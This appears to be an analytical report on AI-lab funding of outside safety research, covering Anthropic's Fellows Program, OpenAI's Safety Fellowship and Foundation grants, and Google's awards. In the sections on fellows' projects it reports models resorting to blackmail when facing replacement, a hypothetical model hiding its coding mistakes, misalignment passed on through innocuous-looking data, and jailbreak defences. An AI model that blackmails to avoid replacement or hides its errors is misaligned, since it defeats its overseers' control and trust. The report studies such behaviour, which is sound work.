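Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025. It mainly wanted mid-career engineers and researchers who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. It offered them $2,100 a week, plus a shared research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute or human data (usually examples that people are paid to write or grade).

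The second round, which started in October 2025, was less secure for the fellows. Anthropic guaranteed only about two months and planned to decide in mid-December whether to extend fellows for four more, "based on how well the collaboration is going". Mentors could therefore end a weak project early, but fellows who left a job to join had only about two months of guaranteed income.

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic set the fellowship's length at four months for all fellows, again with a possible extension. The stipend rose to $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. The research budget had already risen to about $15,000 a month per fellow, according to a 2025 Anthropic job advertisement for someone to lead the program.

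At the pilot's rates, a fellow's stipend and research budget came to about $115,000 for six months. At the 2026 rates, they come to about $125,000 for four months, so Anthropic pays slightly more per fellow for two-thirds of the time. At the 2026 rates, 100 fellows would cost about $12.5 million, more than the whole announced budget of the Fast Grants. That figure excludes benefits, office space and mentors' time, which may well be the scarcest of the three.

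Pay may be rising again. A job site's copy of an Anthropic listing for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027 gives a weekly stipend of $4,615, equivalent to about $240,000 a year. It isn't clear whether fellows doing safety research will get the same.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic put the total at more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

### Getting in

Anyone applying for an OpenAI grant needed a research proposal. An applicant to Anthropic's program needs strong Python skills and doesn't have to propose a project at all. Anthropic published the most detailed account of its selection process for the October 2025 cohort:

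1. The applicant sends an application and names references.
2. They take a 90-minute coding test in Python, while Anthropic collects written feedback from the references.
3. They have a 55-minute coding interview, with no machine learning in it.
4. They spend 15 minutes discussing research ideas with a team lead and five hours on a research project at home, followed by a half-hour review. Anthropic phones the references.
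5. Successful applicants get an offer and normally have a week to accept it.

The selection process resembles how a technology company hires an engineer. The coding rounds come first, so a thoughtful researcher who programs slowly would probably drop out before anyone heard their ideas. But it gives people with no academic record a real chance. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

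For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic handed over applications and interviews to Constellation, which also runs the Berkeley workspace that fellows use. The selection stages stayed broadly the same.

Fellows must have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them. A candidate living in India or Brazil would have to obtain a work permit for a four-month placement, which is rarely practical. University grants don't have this problem, because the money can go wherever the researcher already works.

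### From pitch to paper

Anthropic narrows the list of projects before its researchers pitch them to the fellows. As Anthropic described the role in 2025, the program lead collected proposals from the company's researchers, asked for feedback on them and coordinated the choice of the best ones. The lead then matched fellows to projects and mentors based on their skills and interests.

In the October 2025 round, fellows and mentors talked several times during the first week before choosing a project. Fellows then worked 40 hours a week. Under the pilot's terms, they met with their mentors weekly to discuss research and could reach them on Slack between meetings. They could work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, and could visit Anthropic's offices but were not based at them.

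In the pilot, fellows were to do all their research on public APIs and open models. Anthropic now says they will "primarily" use these tools, which allows exceptions. Using only public tools lets outsiders repeat the experiments and protects Anthropic's secrets, but it keeps most fellows from studying Claude's internals.

The employment arrangements are also unusual. Under the pilot's terms, fellows would "not be officially employed by Anthropic". For the second round, Anthropic said that a third-party "talent partner" would employ them, and that those in the United States would have access to health insurance and a retirement plan. The arrangement only narrowly meets the definition of an external program, because Anthropic supplied the project, the supervisor and the compute, even though another company was the legal employer. A fellow's working week is probably much more like that of a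 junior researcher at Anthropic than that of a professor with a grant.

Anthropic wanted every pilot fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a research paper. In later listings, it asks for "a public output", with a paper as the main example. This looser target is sensible because some of the most useful results have been software.

Anthropic has come to depend on these collaborations. In the advertisement for a program lead, it wrote that the fellowship "and similar programs" had recently led to a majority of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. Because that figure includes other programs, it doesn't show how much the fellowship itself contributed. Still, outside researchers are a regular part of how the team works, and ending the program would slow Anthropic's own research.

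Anthropic has also become more direct about hiring. For the pilot, it asked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. Less than a year later, it was looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It added that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire", though it has never guaranteed anyone a job.

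### What the success rates measure

Anthropic has published several sets of results for the program. They sound alike but measure different things.

| Where the figures appeared | Research output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts | First cohort: "over 80% of fellows produced papers" | "Over 40% of the fellows subsequently joined Anthropic full-time" |
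| Anthropic's security listing for the same cohorts | "In our previous cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers" | "over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer" |
| Anthropic's reinforcement learning listing, for a start in late September 2026 | "In one of our earlier cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers" | "25-50% of fellows received a full-time offer" |
| Anthropic's program page, autumn 2026 | "Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship" | "Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts subsequently joined Anthropic" |

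The drops in papers, from 80% to 65%, and in hires, from 40% to 35%, don't support the conclusion that the program is getting worse.

If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, "over 40%" could mean as few as five to seven people. One fellow deciding differently would have moved the rate by seven to ten percentage points, so the drop from over 40% to over 35% could easily be chance. The number of people hired has almost certainly risen a lot. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, 35% of them would be more than 50 people.

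The fall in the publication rate may mostly reflect timing. Research takes months to write up, and a growing program always has many people who started recently. Suppose that exactly 200 fellows have taken part, 130 of them (65%) have published, and 40 are still in the middle of their projects with nothing out yet. Then 130 of the 160 who have finished have published, which is 81%, and the rate hasn't fallen. The 40 is hypothetical, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether it counts current fellows. But it planned to start one cohort in July 2026 and another in late September, so it's plausible that about that many fellows are still working on their projects.

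"Produced papers" and "published work" also mean different things. A fellow with an unpublished draft might count only under the first, and a fellow who released a software tool but no paper might count only under the second, so it's hard to say which is stricter.

The job figures have a similar problem. At about the same time, Anthropic used "over 40%" for both the share of fellows who received an offer and the share who joined, although some people turn down offers. Perhaps nearly everyone accepted, or perhaps whoever wrote the listing treated the two as interchangeable. The autumn 2026 figure is narrower again because it counts fellows who joined "to work full-time on AI safety", which might exclude a fellow who took an engineering job elsewhere in the company.

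The program's newer tracks, not all of which are about safety, could also have lowered the publication rate, since an engineering project may not lead to a paper. They are unlikely to explain the hiring figure, because they took their first fellows in July 2026 at the earliest, and a four-month fellowship starting then would not end until November.

There may still have been some real decline. Anthropic attributed the 80% figure to its "first cohort", then to its "previous cohorts", then to "one of our earlier cohorts". The last phrase would be an odd choice if every cohort had done as well. The range of 25% to 50% for job offers also suggests that at least one cohort had a rate well below 40%.

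All these numbers are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) and Rumage both repeat the company's claim that 25% to 50% of fellows received job offers, without independently checking it. Outsiders can check some of the publications, because Anthropic lists fellows' projects on its Alignment Science blog. To check the hiring rate, they would need to know who the fellows were and where each went. Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety at other organizations, but doesn't give a number.

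### Subliminal learning

In one project from the program, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, whose mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, studied what one model can learn from another model's output. Developers often train models on text written by other models because it is cheap and plentiful. They can filter out anything undesirable first, and the project tested whether that filtering is enough.

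In the basic experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers that have no apparent connection with owls. The researchers then train a "student" model on these sequences, and afterwards the student prefers owls too.

Anthropic reports that misalignment spreads from a teacher model in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. The teacher model can pass it on through data that looks innocent, even after rigorous filtering.

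The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, meaning that both began as copies of one model. This suggests that the signal depends on the particular weights the two models have in common, because a different model should also be able to learn from an ordinary hidden message about owls. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers seems to pull its weights towards the teacher's, which also gives it the preference for owls. That would also explain why filters fail, since no individual number is suspicious.

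This restriction also limits the danger, since a developer who trains a model on output from an unrelated one should be safe from this effect. But companies have good reasons to train a new version of a model on output from an older version. If the older version has a flaw that nobody has noticed, inspecting the training data may not reveal it.

The experiment with owls and number sequences also differs greatly from the training of a commercial model, which mixes data from many sources. It shows that the effect exists, but not how strong it would be in such a mixture. For a developer, the strength of the effect is probably the more pressing question.

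### Blackmail in a simulated company

In another project, fellows tested what 16 frontier models from several developers do when their situation gives them a reason to misbehave. They placed the models in simulated companies, where each model could send emails on its own and read sensitive information. In some tests the model faced replacement, and in others its goals conflicted with the company's.

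Anthropic reports that, under these pressures, models from different labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. The company email a model reads may reveal both that someone plans to replace it and something that person would rather keep private, and the model could connect the two without being told to.

The range of models is the best part of the design, because similar behavior across labs points to a shared cause, such as the human writing all these models learn from or the methods developers use to train them. If only one company's models had behaved badly, the obvious explanation would have been a mistake in that company's training. Anthropic's own models were among those that misbehaved, so the company published a result that was embarrassing for itself as well as its competitors.

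The results are not a reliable estimate of how often deployed models blackmail people, because the researchers built situations in which bad behavior was likely. Real companies rarely put a threat to the model and the material for blackmail in the same inbox. A model might also recognize an artificial story and continue it the way such stories usually go, in which case its behavior would reflect the conventions of fiction more than the model's goals.

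But the project was a stress test of whether current safety training reliably prevents this behavior, and one clear failure is enough to show that it doesn't, however contrived the situation. The objection that the model may have thought it was playing a part is harder to dismiss. It matters less for a model that can send real emails, though, because an email does the same damage whatever the model thought.

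### Tools for tracing a model's reasoning

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on interpretability, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. They gave other researchers a way to make attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps inside a model that led to a particular output. Each point in the graph is usually a feature, a pattern of activity that researchers can connect with a concept. The links show how strongly one feature influenced another.

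A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might have memorised the whole answer, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then recall that the capital is Austin. The output is "Austin" either way, so it doesn't show which method the model used. An attribution graph might show a feature for Texas between the question and the answer. A researcher could then test whether the model relies on that feature by turning it down and turning a California feature up. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the model was probably using the intermediate step.

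The fellows' tools let users trace a graph on supported models, annotate it, and change the value of a feature to see what happens to the output. This last step is essential because a graph alone is only a hypothesis about what the model did.

Anthropic says the graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially". An incomplete graph can be misleading, especially if it omits what a safety researcher was looking for. The tools also work on a limited set of models, so a finding may not carry over to larger ones.

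Of the three projects, this one probably did the most for researchers who have no connection with Anthropic, because a working tool lets a doctoral student with modest resources investigate questions beyond those in the paper. Anthropic benefits too, since more people learn to use methods that its interpretability team favours. I still consider the release a contribution to the field, because anyone can use the tools to reach conclusions that Anthropic doesn't like.

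### Work that Anthropic put to use

Some of the fellows' research has been directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers cannot train a model against every jailbreak in advance because attackers keep inventing new ones. The fellow's method uses a handful of observed attacks to block the entire class they belong to.

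Anthropic says this work became "a key component" of its ASL3 deployment safeguards, the protections it applies to models above a certain level of risk. No outside evidence shows how much difference the method made. If that description is right, the company got an important part of a product's defences from one fellow for roughly the cost of a stipend and some compute. The public presumably benefited too, if the safeguards work.

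In another project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, built AI agents that searched for flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically. The agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and, separately, discovered two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic concluded that AI could now carry out profitable attacks on its own. The work is useful to people who defend such systems, but it is research on misuse and offers little evidence about whether a model does what its developer intends.

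### The widening beyond alignment

The pilot was entirely about safety. Its research areas were overseeing very capable models, defending models against attack, building models with deliberate flaws, interpretability, and the welfare of AI systems. The first four are clearly alignment research or close to it.

Anthropic added a parallel program in AI security for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. By mid-May it had opened applications for a much broader scheme, and Anthropic listed five tracks:

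- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- economics and societal impacts

The reinforcement learning track is the furthest from the original purpose. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts. An "environment" is a set of tasks with a way to score them. According to Anthropic's listing, fellows might build environments for safety-related tasks, which could well be alignment research. They might also build environments that improve Claude's capabilities in their own area of expertise, which is product development. None of the seven mentors the listing names appears on the list for that year's safety fellows.

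Business Today describes the systems track, like the reinforcement learning track, as suited to engineers who want to train, evaluate and debug large models at scale. Economics fellows study subjects such as the effect of AI on jobs. That research may be valuable, but it isn't about making models reliable.

Anthropic also changed how it described the program. The pilot was "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", while the later version exists "to foster AI research and engineering talent". Anthropic asked for pilot candidates who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Across the five tracks, it asks for people who want AI to be "safe and beneficial for society as a whole", a goal few people would disagree with.

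The intended audience may be changing too. The pilot focused on mid-career technical professionals. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office, recommended the fellowship to recent graduates and students finishing in December. This is weak evidence, since a careers office writes for students.

There is a reasonable case for a single program with several tracks. The tracks need overlapping skills, so a good engineer can contribute to more than one. Some research is also hard to classify. For example, the reinforcement learning track offers a project on how models generalise from their training, which might help people make models both safer and more capable.

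Anthropic considers applicants for all five tracks by default, although it asks for their preferences. So someone who applied out of concern about AI risk could be offered work on making Claude more capable. They could decline, but a person new to the field with only one offer, from a famous company, might not feel free to.

Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It says that Constellation supports only the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic itself supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". It was also working to separate the applications for future rounds, which would improve the program and make it easier to judge from outside.

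Anthropic's separate fellowships for scientists and philosophers are really jobs, and they show how the Fellows Program differs from employment. The pilot for scientists, due to run from June to September 2026, offered about $3,800 a week for work in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with access to internal evaluation tools. Its purpose was to improve Claude's scientific abilities. Business Today reports that more than 20 people took part and that their datasets and tests now inform Claude's training. A reinforcement learning fellow in the Fellows Program who builds environments to improve Claude would do much the same work for almost the same stipend. The main differences are that this fellow would mostly use outside tools and aim to publish.

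The fellowship was an alignment program for most of its first year and a half. Since mid-2026 it has been a general research fellowship with a large safety component, and only the safety track and parts of the security and reinforcement learning tracks count as support for outside alignment research. Most of the 200 or so fellows probably did such research, because the other tracks started so late. But Anthropic gives no breakdown by track, and as the newer tracks fill up, the total number of fellows will become an increasingly poor measure of how much alignment research the company funds.

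## OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants, 2026

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, sixteen months after Anthropic launched a similar one. The two programs offer nearly identical terms. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had promised to give away at least $1 billion within a year. Some of that money is for research on making models safe, and even a small share of the $1 billion would exceed what the fellowship costs.

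### The terms of the fellowship

The pilot fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes it as a six-month program, but the dates span 21 working weeks, a little under five months. Fellows get $3,850 a week, up to $15,000 a month for compute, and API credits, according to *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. At those rates, each fellow costs roughly $150,000. A cohort of 30 would cost about $4.5 million, less than half what OpenAI announced for the Fast Grants.

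Anthropic pays its 2026 safety fellows $3,850 a week, the same as OpenAI, and gives them about the same compute budget. The obvious explanation is that the companies want the same people and neither can offer less than the other, but Constellation, a partner of both programs, may instead have suggested a standard rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Both programs use its workspace in Berkeley, and OpenAI told applicants to send their questions to a Constellation email address.

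Applicants filled in a form and supplied references, and later stages included technical tests and interviews with mentors. OpenAI didn't require particular academic credentials, and it welcomed people from social science, privacy and cybersecurity as well as computer science. It promised to reply by 25 July, almost 12 weeks after applications closed on 3 May, whereas it had promised Fast Grants applicants an answer in four weeks. Someone who heard on the last day had about seven weeks to leave a job and perhaps move to Berkeley before the fellowship began. Fellows may work remotely, although Exame reports that OpenAI recommends working in person.

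OpenAI was more flexible than Anthropic about visas. According to Exame, foreign students and exchange visitors who already had permission to work in the United States could apply, and OpenAI would consider people with other visas case by case.

The fellowship's priority areas are much broader than the three directions that headed OpenAI's list in 2023. One is plainly alignment research: "agentic oversight", which means supervising AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as an agent that edits files and sends messages faster than anyone can check. Others are privacy-preserving safety methods and severe misuse. Detecting criminal use of a chatbot without reading everyone's conversations would be valuable, for example, but it would do little to show whether the model does what its developer intends.

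OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the size of the cohort or the names of the fellows. Without a list of projects, it's impossible to say how much of the program is alignment research. The fellows have until February 2027 to finish their papers, benchmarks and datasets.

The fellows also depend on the models OpenAI makes available through its API. If OpenAI delays a model or restricts what the model will do, a project built around it could stall, and the fellow would have little time to start again in a 21-week program. It isn't publicly known whether this has happened in the pilot.

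Outsiders can also work with OpenAI's safety researchers through MATS, the independent program in Berkeley and London. OpenAI's Micah Carroll, who studies deception by AI systems and how to monitor them, is a mentor there. So some of the people OpenAI chose for its fellowship could probably have had an OpenAI mentor without it. The fellowship adds more places and more money for compute, and it lets OpenAI control who gets in.

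### The New Yorker article and the timing

OpenAI posted the announcement on social media at 12:12 PM, according to The Next Web. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

The article reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It also reported that, in its tax filings, the company had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities and had deleted "safely" from its mission statement. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant by the term and said it was "not, like, a thing". Farrow drew attention to the timing of the fellowship.

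OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in May 2024. The company dissolved a second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) It disbanded a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but that seems imprecise, since Mission Alignment must have started around October 2024, some five months after Superalignment closed.

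The fellowship needed preparation, so OpenAI can't have launched it in reaction to the published article, but it could have been reacting to the reporters' earlier questions. OpenAI's partner, Constellation, was already handling applications for Anthropic's fellowship. With that help, OpenAI could probably have prepared an announcement in a few weeks, especially for a program that wouldn't start until September.

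A more modest suspicion is that OpenAI had already planned the fellowship and timed the announcement to coincide with the article. If it had instead announced the program on a random one of the 44 working days in March and April, the chance of matching the article's date would have been about 2%. But critics would have been just as suspicious of an announcement the day before or at any time in the following week, and counting those days raises the chance to about one in six. OpenAI also attracts so much critical coverage that almost any safety announcement it makes will fall close to an unflattering story.

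It is therefore quite possible that the timing was a coincidence. OpenAI could also very easily have moved a finished announcement by a few days, and it would not be surprising if it had. That would explain why the company announced the fellowship on a Monday in April, but we would learn very little about why the fellowship exists, because a communications department would pick a helpful day for a sincere program too.

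The program's design is better evidence, and it doesn't look much like an attempt to distract from a bad story. A company trying to do that would want a large number to announce, like OpenAI's $10 million in 2023, but OpenAI gave no figure for this program's budget or number of fellows. It had also resumed supporting outside research before the article appeared, with a gift to the Alignment Project on 19 February.

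That gift came in the same month that OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, but the earlier record doesn't show a habit of announcing money for outsiders whenever it shuts a team. OpenAI launched the Fast Grants when the Superalignment team was five months old and apparently thriving. None of its main outside programs followed the closures of May and October 2024, even though the company surely most needed good publicity about safety after losing Superalignment.

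The strongest evidence that OpenAI runs the fellowship for its reputation is that it has said nothing about the cohort. If it never publishes who took part or what they found after the fellowship ends in February, that explanation will be considerably more plausible. For now, recruiting explains the facts best, because OpenAI's own staff interview the candidates and supervise them for several months, and the company pays the same weekly rate as its closest competitor.

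### Whether fellows can replace an internal team

The Next Web also asked whether an outside fellowship can make up for safety teams that a company has closed, which is a more important question than the timing. OpenAI never claimed that it could. The company explained the role of outside researchers most fully when it announced the February gift. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do research that requires advanced models and a lot of compute. The statement added that independent teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", including theoretical work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

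This is a sensible division of labour, and it's a good argument for giving money to mathematicians and economists through an independent fund, but a much worse one for the Safety Fellowship. OpenAI wants its fellows to do "empirically grounded" work under its own mentors and to have a finished product after 21 weeks. Hardly anyone could develop a new theory of alignment on those terms, which give fellows less freedom than a professor with a grant has. The fellows also don't get the internal access that OpenAI says makes research inside a lab special.

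If a model learned to hide its mistakes when it writes code, a fellow with API credits could do valuable research on the problem. They could discover it by giving the model thousands of tasks and checking its reports against what the code does. They could then measure how often it happens and which instructions make it worse, and publish a test so that other people can look for the same problem in other models.

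An employee with full access could also run the same test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training to see when the behavior began. If it appeared just after the company started rewarding the model for passing automatic checks, that reward would be a likely cause, and the employee could test this by retraining the model with a different one. They could also look at the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the mistake it fails to report. They could do all this before anyone outside the company had used the model, whereas a fellow can normally start only once it is on sale.

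An internal safety team can argue for delaying a release, even if it often loses. A fellow can raise concerns with their mentor, but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what happens after that. The fellowship also relies on internal researchers to mentor fellows, so it would get worse if OpenAI reduced its safety staff.

There are also good arguments for funding outside research. An internal team lasts only as long as the company wants it, as three closures in under two years show. Outsiders can also say things that employees can't, although a fellow who hopes for a job at OpenAI may not feel much freer than an employee. A good benchmark is useful to every lab, including those that still have safety teams.

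Fellows on 21-week placements can't do the work of a permanent team that studies models before release. Independent researchers would come closer if OpenAI gave them early access to its models and someone else funded them for several years. The OpenAI Foundation is one of very few organizations that might be able to arrange both.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a subsidiary in 2019 that could pay investors a limited profit. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to take a stated public purpose into account. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation also kept control of the company. A 26% stake wouldn't normally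 be enough for that, so its control must come from the company's governing rules.

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, co-founded OpenAI.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. These holdings make it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report on the foundation's latest tax filing.

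The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its assets. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it files as a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply. But the foundation had held its new stake for only two months by the end of 2025, and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

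In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. On 24 March 2026 Taylor pledged at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take at least 25 years.

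The foundation seems to be keeping the smaller promise. 凤凰网 reports that by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

### Model safety within "AI resilience"

"AI resilience" is the foundation's term for everything society needs in order to cope with the risks of AI. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, divides the program's initial work into four areas:

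- preventing engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems
- AI model safety
- the effects of AI on young people

He openly contrasts this with the view of OpenAI's early team, which thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considers that work critical, but now regards it as "only one part of the puzzle". This position is defensible, because a perfectly obedient model would be very dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to make a pathogen. But it means alignment researchers have to compete for the program's money with vaccine developers, hospital security staff and child psychologists.

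A few months into the program, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He didn't give the amount for each area or name any recipients. If the foundation had split the money equally among the areas, model safety would have got over $32 million, more than three times the announced budget of the Fast Grants. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

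Model safety is also broader than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation said in a summer 2026 job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, that it would fund independent testing of models, stronger industry standards and foundational safety research. Only the last is mainly alignment research. It includes "AI control", the study of how to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

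The foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" to build its model-safety portfolio when it had already lined up resilience grants worth nine figures. The grantmaker would find promising projects and create new organisations where none existed, but the board would make the final decisions. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, to its board. This should help, because he can probably judge whether a research proposal is good or merely fashionable.

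Public sources give the following picture of how much has gone to model safety.

| Grants | Total | Amount for model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2024 | $7.6 million | About $5.9 million |
| Made in 2025 | About $41 million | Probably less than $1 million |
| First life sciences grants, April 2026 | $100 million | None |
| First AI resilience grants, 2026 | Over $130 million | Not published |
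| Second community fund, October 2026 | $50 million | None |

The 2024 figure consists of the $4.9 million in Superalignment grants and $1 million that Observer reports the nonprofit gave to a separate AI safety fund. The 2025 figure is inferred from Observer's report that the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits that year through its program for community organisations, which leaves about half a million dollars for everything else. Safety's share of the nonprofit's giving thus fell from more than three-quarters to almost nothing within a year.

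If the nonprofit paid any second instalments on multi-year Fast Grants in 2025, they can't have come to much more than half a million dollars. The company or Eric Schmidt might have paid other instalments, or few of the grants may have been multi-year.

The public record for 2026 is too thin to support a conclusion. The three announcements in the table cover $280 million of the $1 billion that the foundation has approved. Some of the rest is for other programs, such as public health data and weather forecasts for small farmers. Model safety may also have received a large unannounced sum.

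Zaremba promised that the foundation would publish its resilience grants "soon". On 1 October 2026, his essay was still the latest news about the program on the foundation's website. That same day, the foundation published *Supporting Communities* (2026), which names all 163 community groups that will share $50 million. The foundation may have reasons to be cautious about naming grantees who work on pathogens or computer security, but these apply much less to a university studying interpretability.

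### A funder with a stake in the results

Unlike most funders of safety research, the foundation has almost all its wealth in one company, OpenAI, whose models its grantees will presumably test. If an evaluation it paid for revealed a serious flaw and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than it has pledged to give away in a year. Even a board acting in good faith might find it easier to approve projects on standards, or on risks common to every lab, than one likely to embarrass OpenAI.

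Because the OpenAI Foundation controls the company, it could in principle insist that its grantees get access to unreleased models, which the company's own safety fellows lack. Other charities can pay for an independent evaluator's time but can't require a lab to give that access. The job advertisement mentions a team that will supply grantees with "AI resources", but doesn't specify whether that means ordinary API credits or more extensive access. There is no public sign so far that any grantee has had internal access.

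Grantees' names may become public even if the foundation never announces them, because American charities have to list most of their larger domestic grants in their tax returns. The 2025 return became public around the beginning of December 2026. If the 2026 return takes as long, outsiders will be able to see in late 2027 who received that year's safety grants.

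## Google and Google DeepMind's funding of academic safety research

Google mainly funds outside researchers through universities, where professors direct the work, and attaches few conditions to the money. But very little of this money pays for alignment research, even in the programs with "safety" in their names. Google doesn't appear to run a fellowship like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Who at Google pays

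Google Research, the company's general research division, runs the Google Academic Research Awards, which are grants to professors on topics that Google chooses.

Google DeepMind's main offer to safety researchers is the June 2026 call on interacting AI agents, made jointly with partners. In October it made a different kind of offer to a larger group of scientists. Up to 200 European researchers, chosen by the European Commission, will share $3 million in computing credits and get specialized models for subjects such as biology and weather forecasting, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*.

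Google.org, the company's charitable arm, made the largest announcements of 2026. In January it named 12 recipients of a $20 million fund for using AI in science (Chowdhry, 2026, *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund*). In November it committed $13 million to doctoral fellowships, including 148 new ones in 38 countries (Yeh, 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*). The fellowships span 11 research areas and include compute and mentoring from Google researchers (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*). The program is for computer science in general, though some fellows may well work on alignment. ITWeb's *Wits researcher wins Google PhD Fellowship for AI machine learning research* profiles a fellow in Johannesburg who studies how human memory could inform the design of AI. He expects to spend three years on the work, far longer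 than any company's safety fellowship.

It isn't always clear which part of Google is paying. Google announced its 2025 academic awards in Google.org's name, but under the application terms, the money may come from Google LLC, an affiliate or a donor-advised fund. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which makes grants on the donor's advice but doesn't report which donor suggested each one. Tax records are therefore unlikely to reveal as much about Google's awards as they did about OpenAI's. Google also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

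### How an academic award works

Professors who supervise students apply by sending Google a proposal of up to five pages on one of that year's topics. Google scores the professor's record, the research, the clarity of the proposal and its fit with the company's AI principles. The research score depends partly on whether the project matches Google Research's own interests. Google tries to have one of its own experts read each proposal, and it alone decides who wins.

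Winners in 2025 got up to $100,000 each, down from a maximum of $150,000 when Google launched the awards in 2024. The money is meant to cover about a year of work. Google pays it to the university and doesn't intend any of it for overheads. Google's earlier faculty awards also had a maximum of $150,000, but most covered only the basic expenses of one graduate student for one year, according to Opportunity Desk (2013). A $100,000 award probably doesn't cover much more than that today.

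Google funds safety research with an "unrestricted gift", so it gives up nearly all formal control once it has paid. Applicants have to describe how they plan to share their code and data, but Google treats this as "simply a statement of your current intentions" and imposes no legal requirements afterwards. A professor can publish embarrassing findings about Gemini without asking Google. Unlike Thinking Machines Lab, Google takes no licence to the results. It takes a licence only to the application, which it may use to judge the proposal and announce the award.

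Google's influence therefore comes almost entirely from choosing the topics and the winners. It also pairs each winner with a "research sponsor", whom it describes as a direct connection to its research community. Google doesn't say how often sponsors and professors meet or what a sponsor must do. A good sponsor could presumably explain which problems matter in a working product, and might notice students worth hiring. But unlike an Anthropic mentor, a sponsor has no formal power over the project.

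### How much of the safety money goes to alignment

Google made 56 awards in 2025. Ten were for quantum neuroscience. Another 26 were for research on trust, safety, security and privacy in which frontier AI was not central according to Google's *Trust, Safety, Security, & Privacy Research*. The remaining 20, under the heading "AI for privacy, safety, and security", are the most likely to include alignment research.

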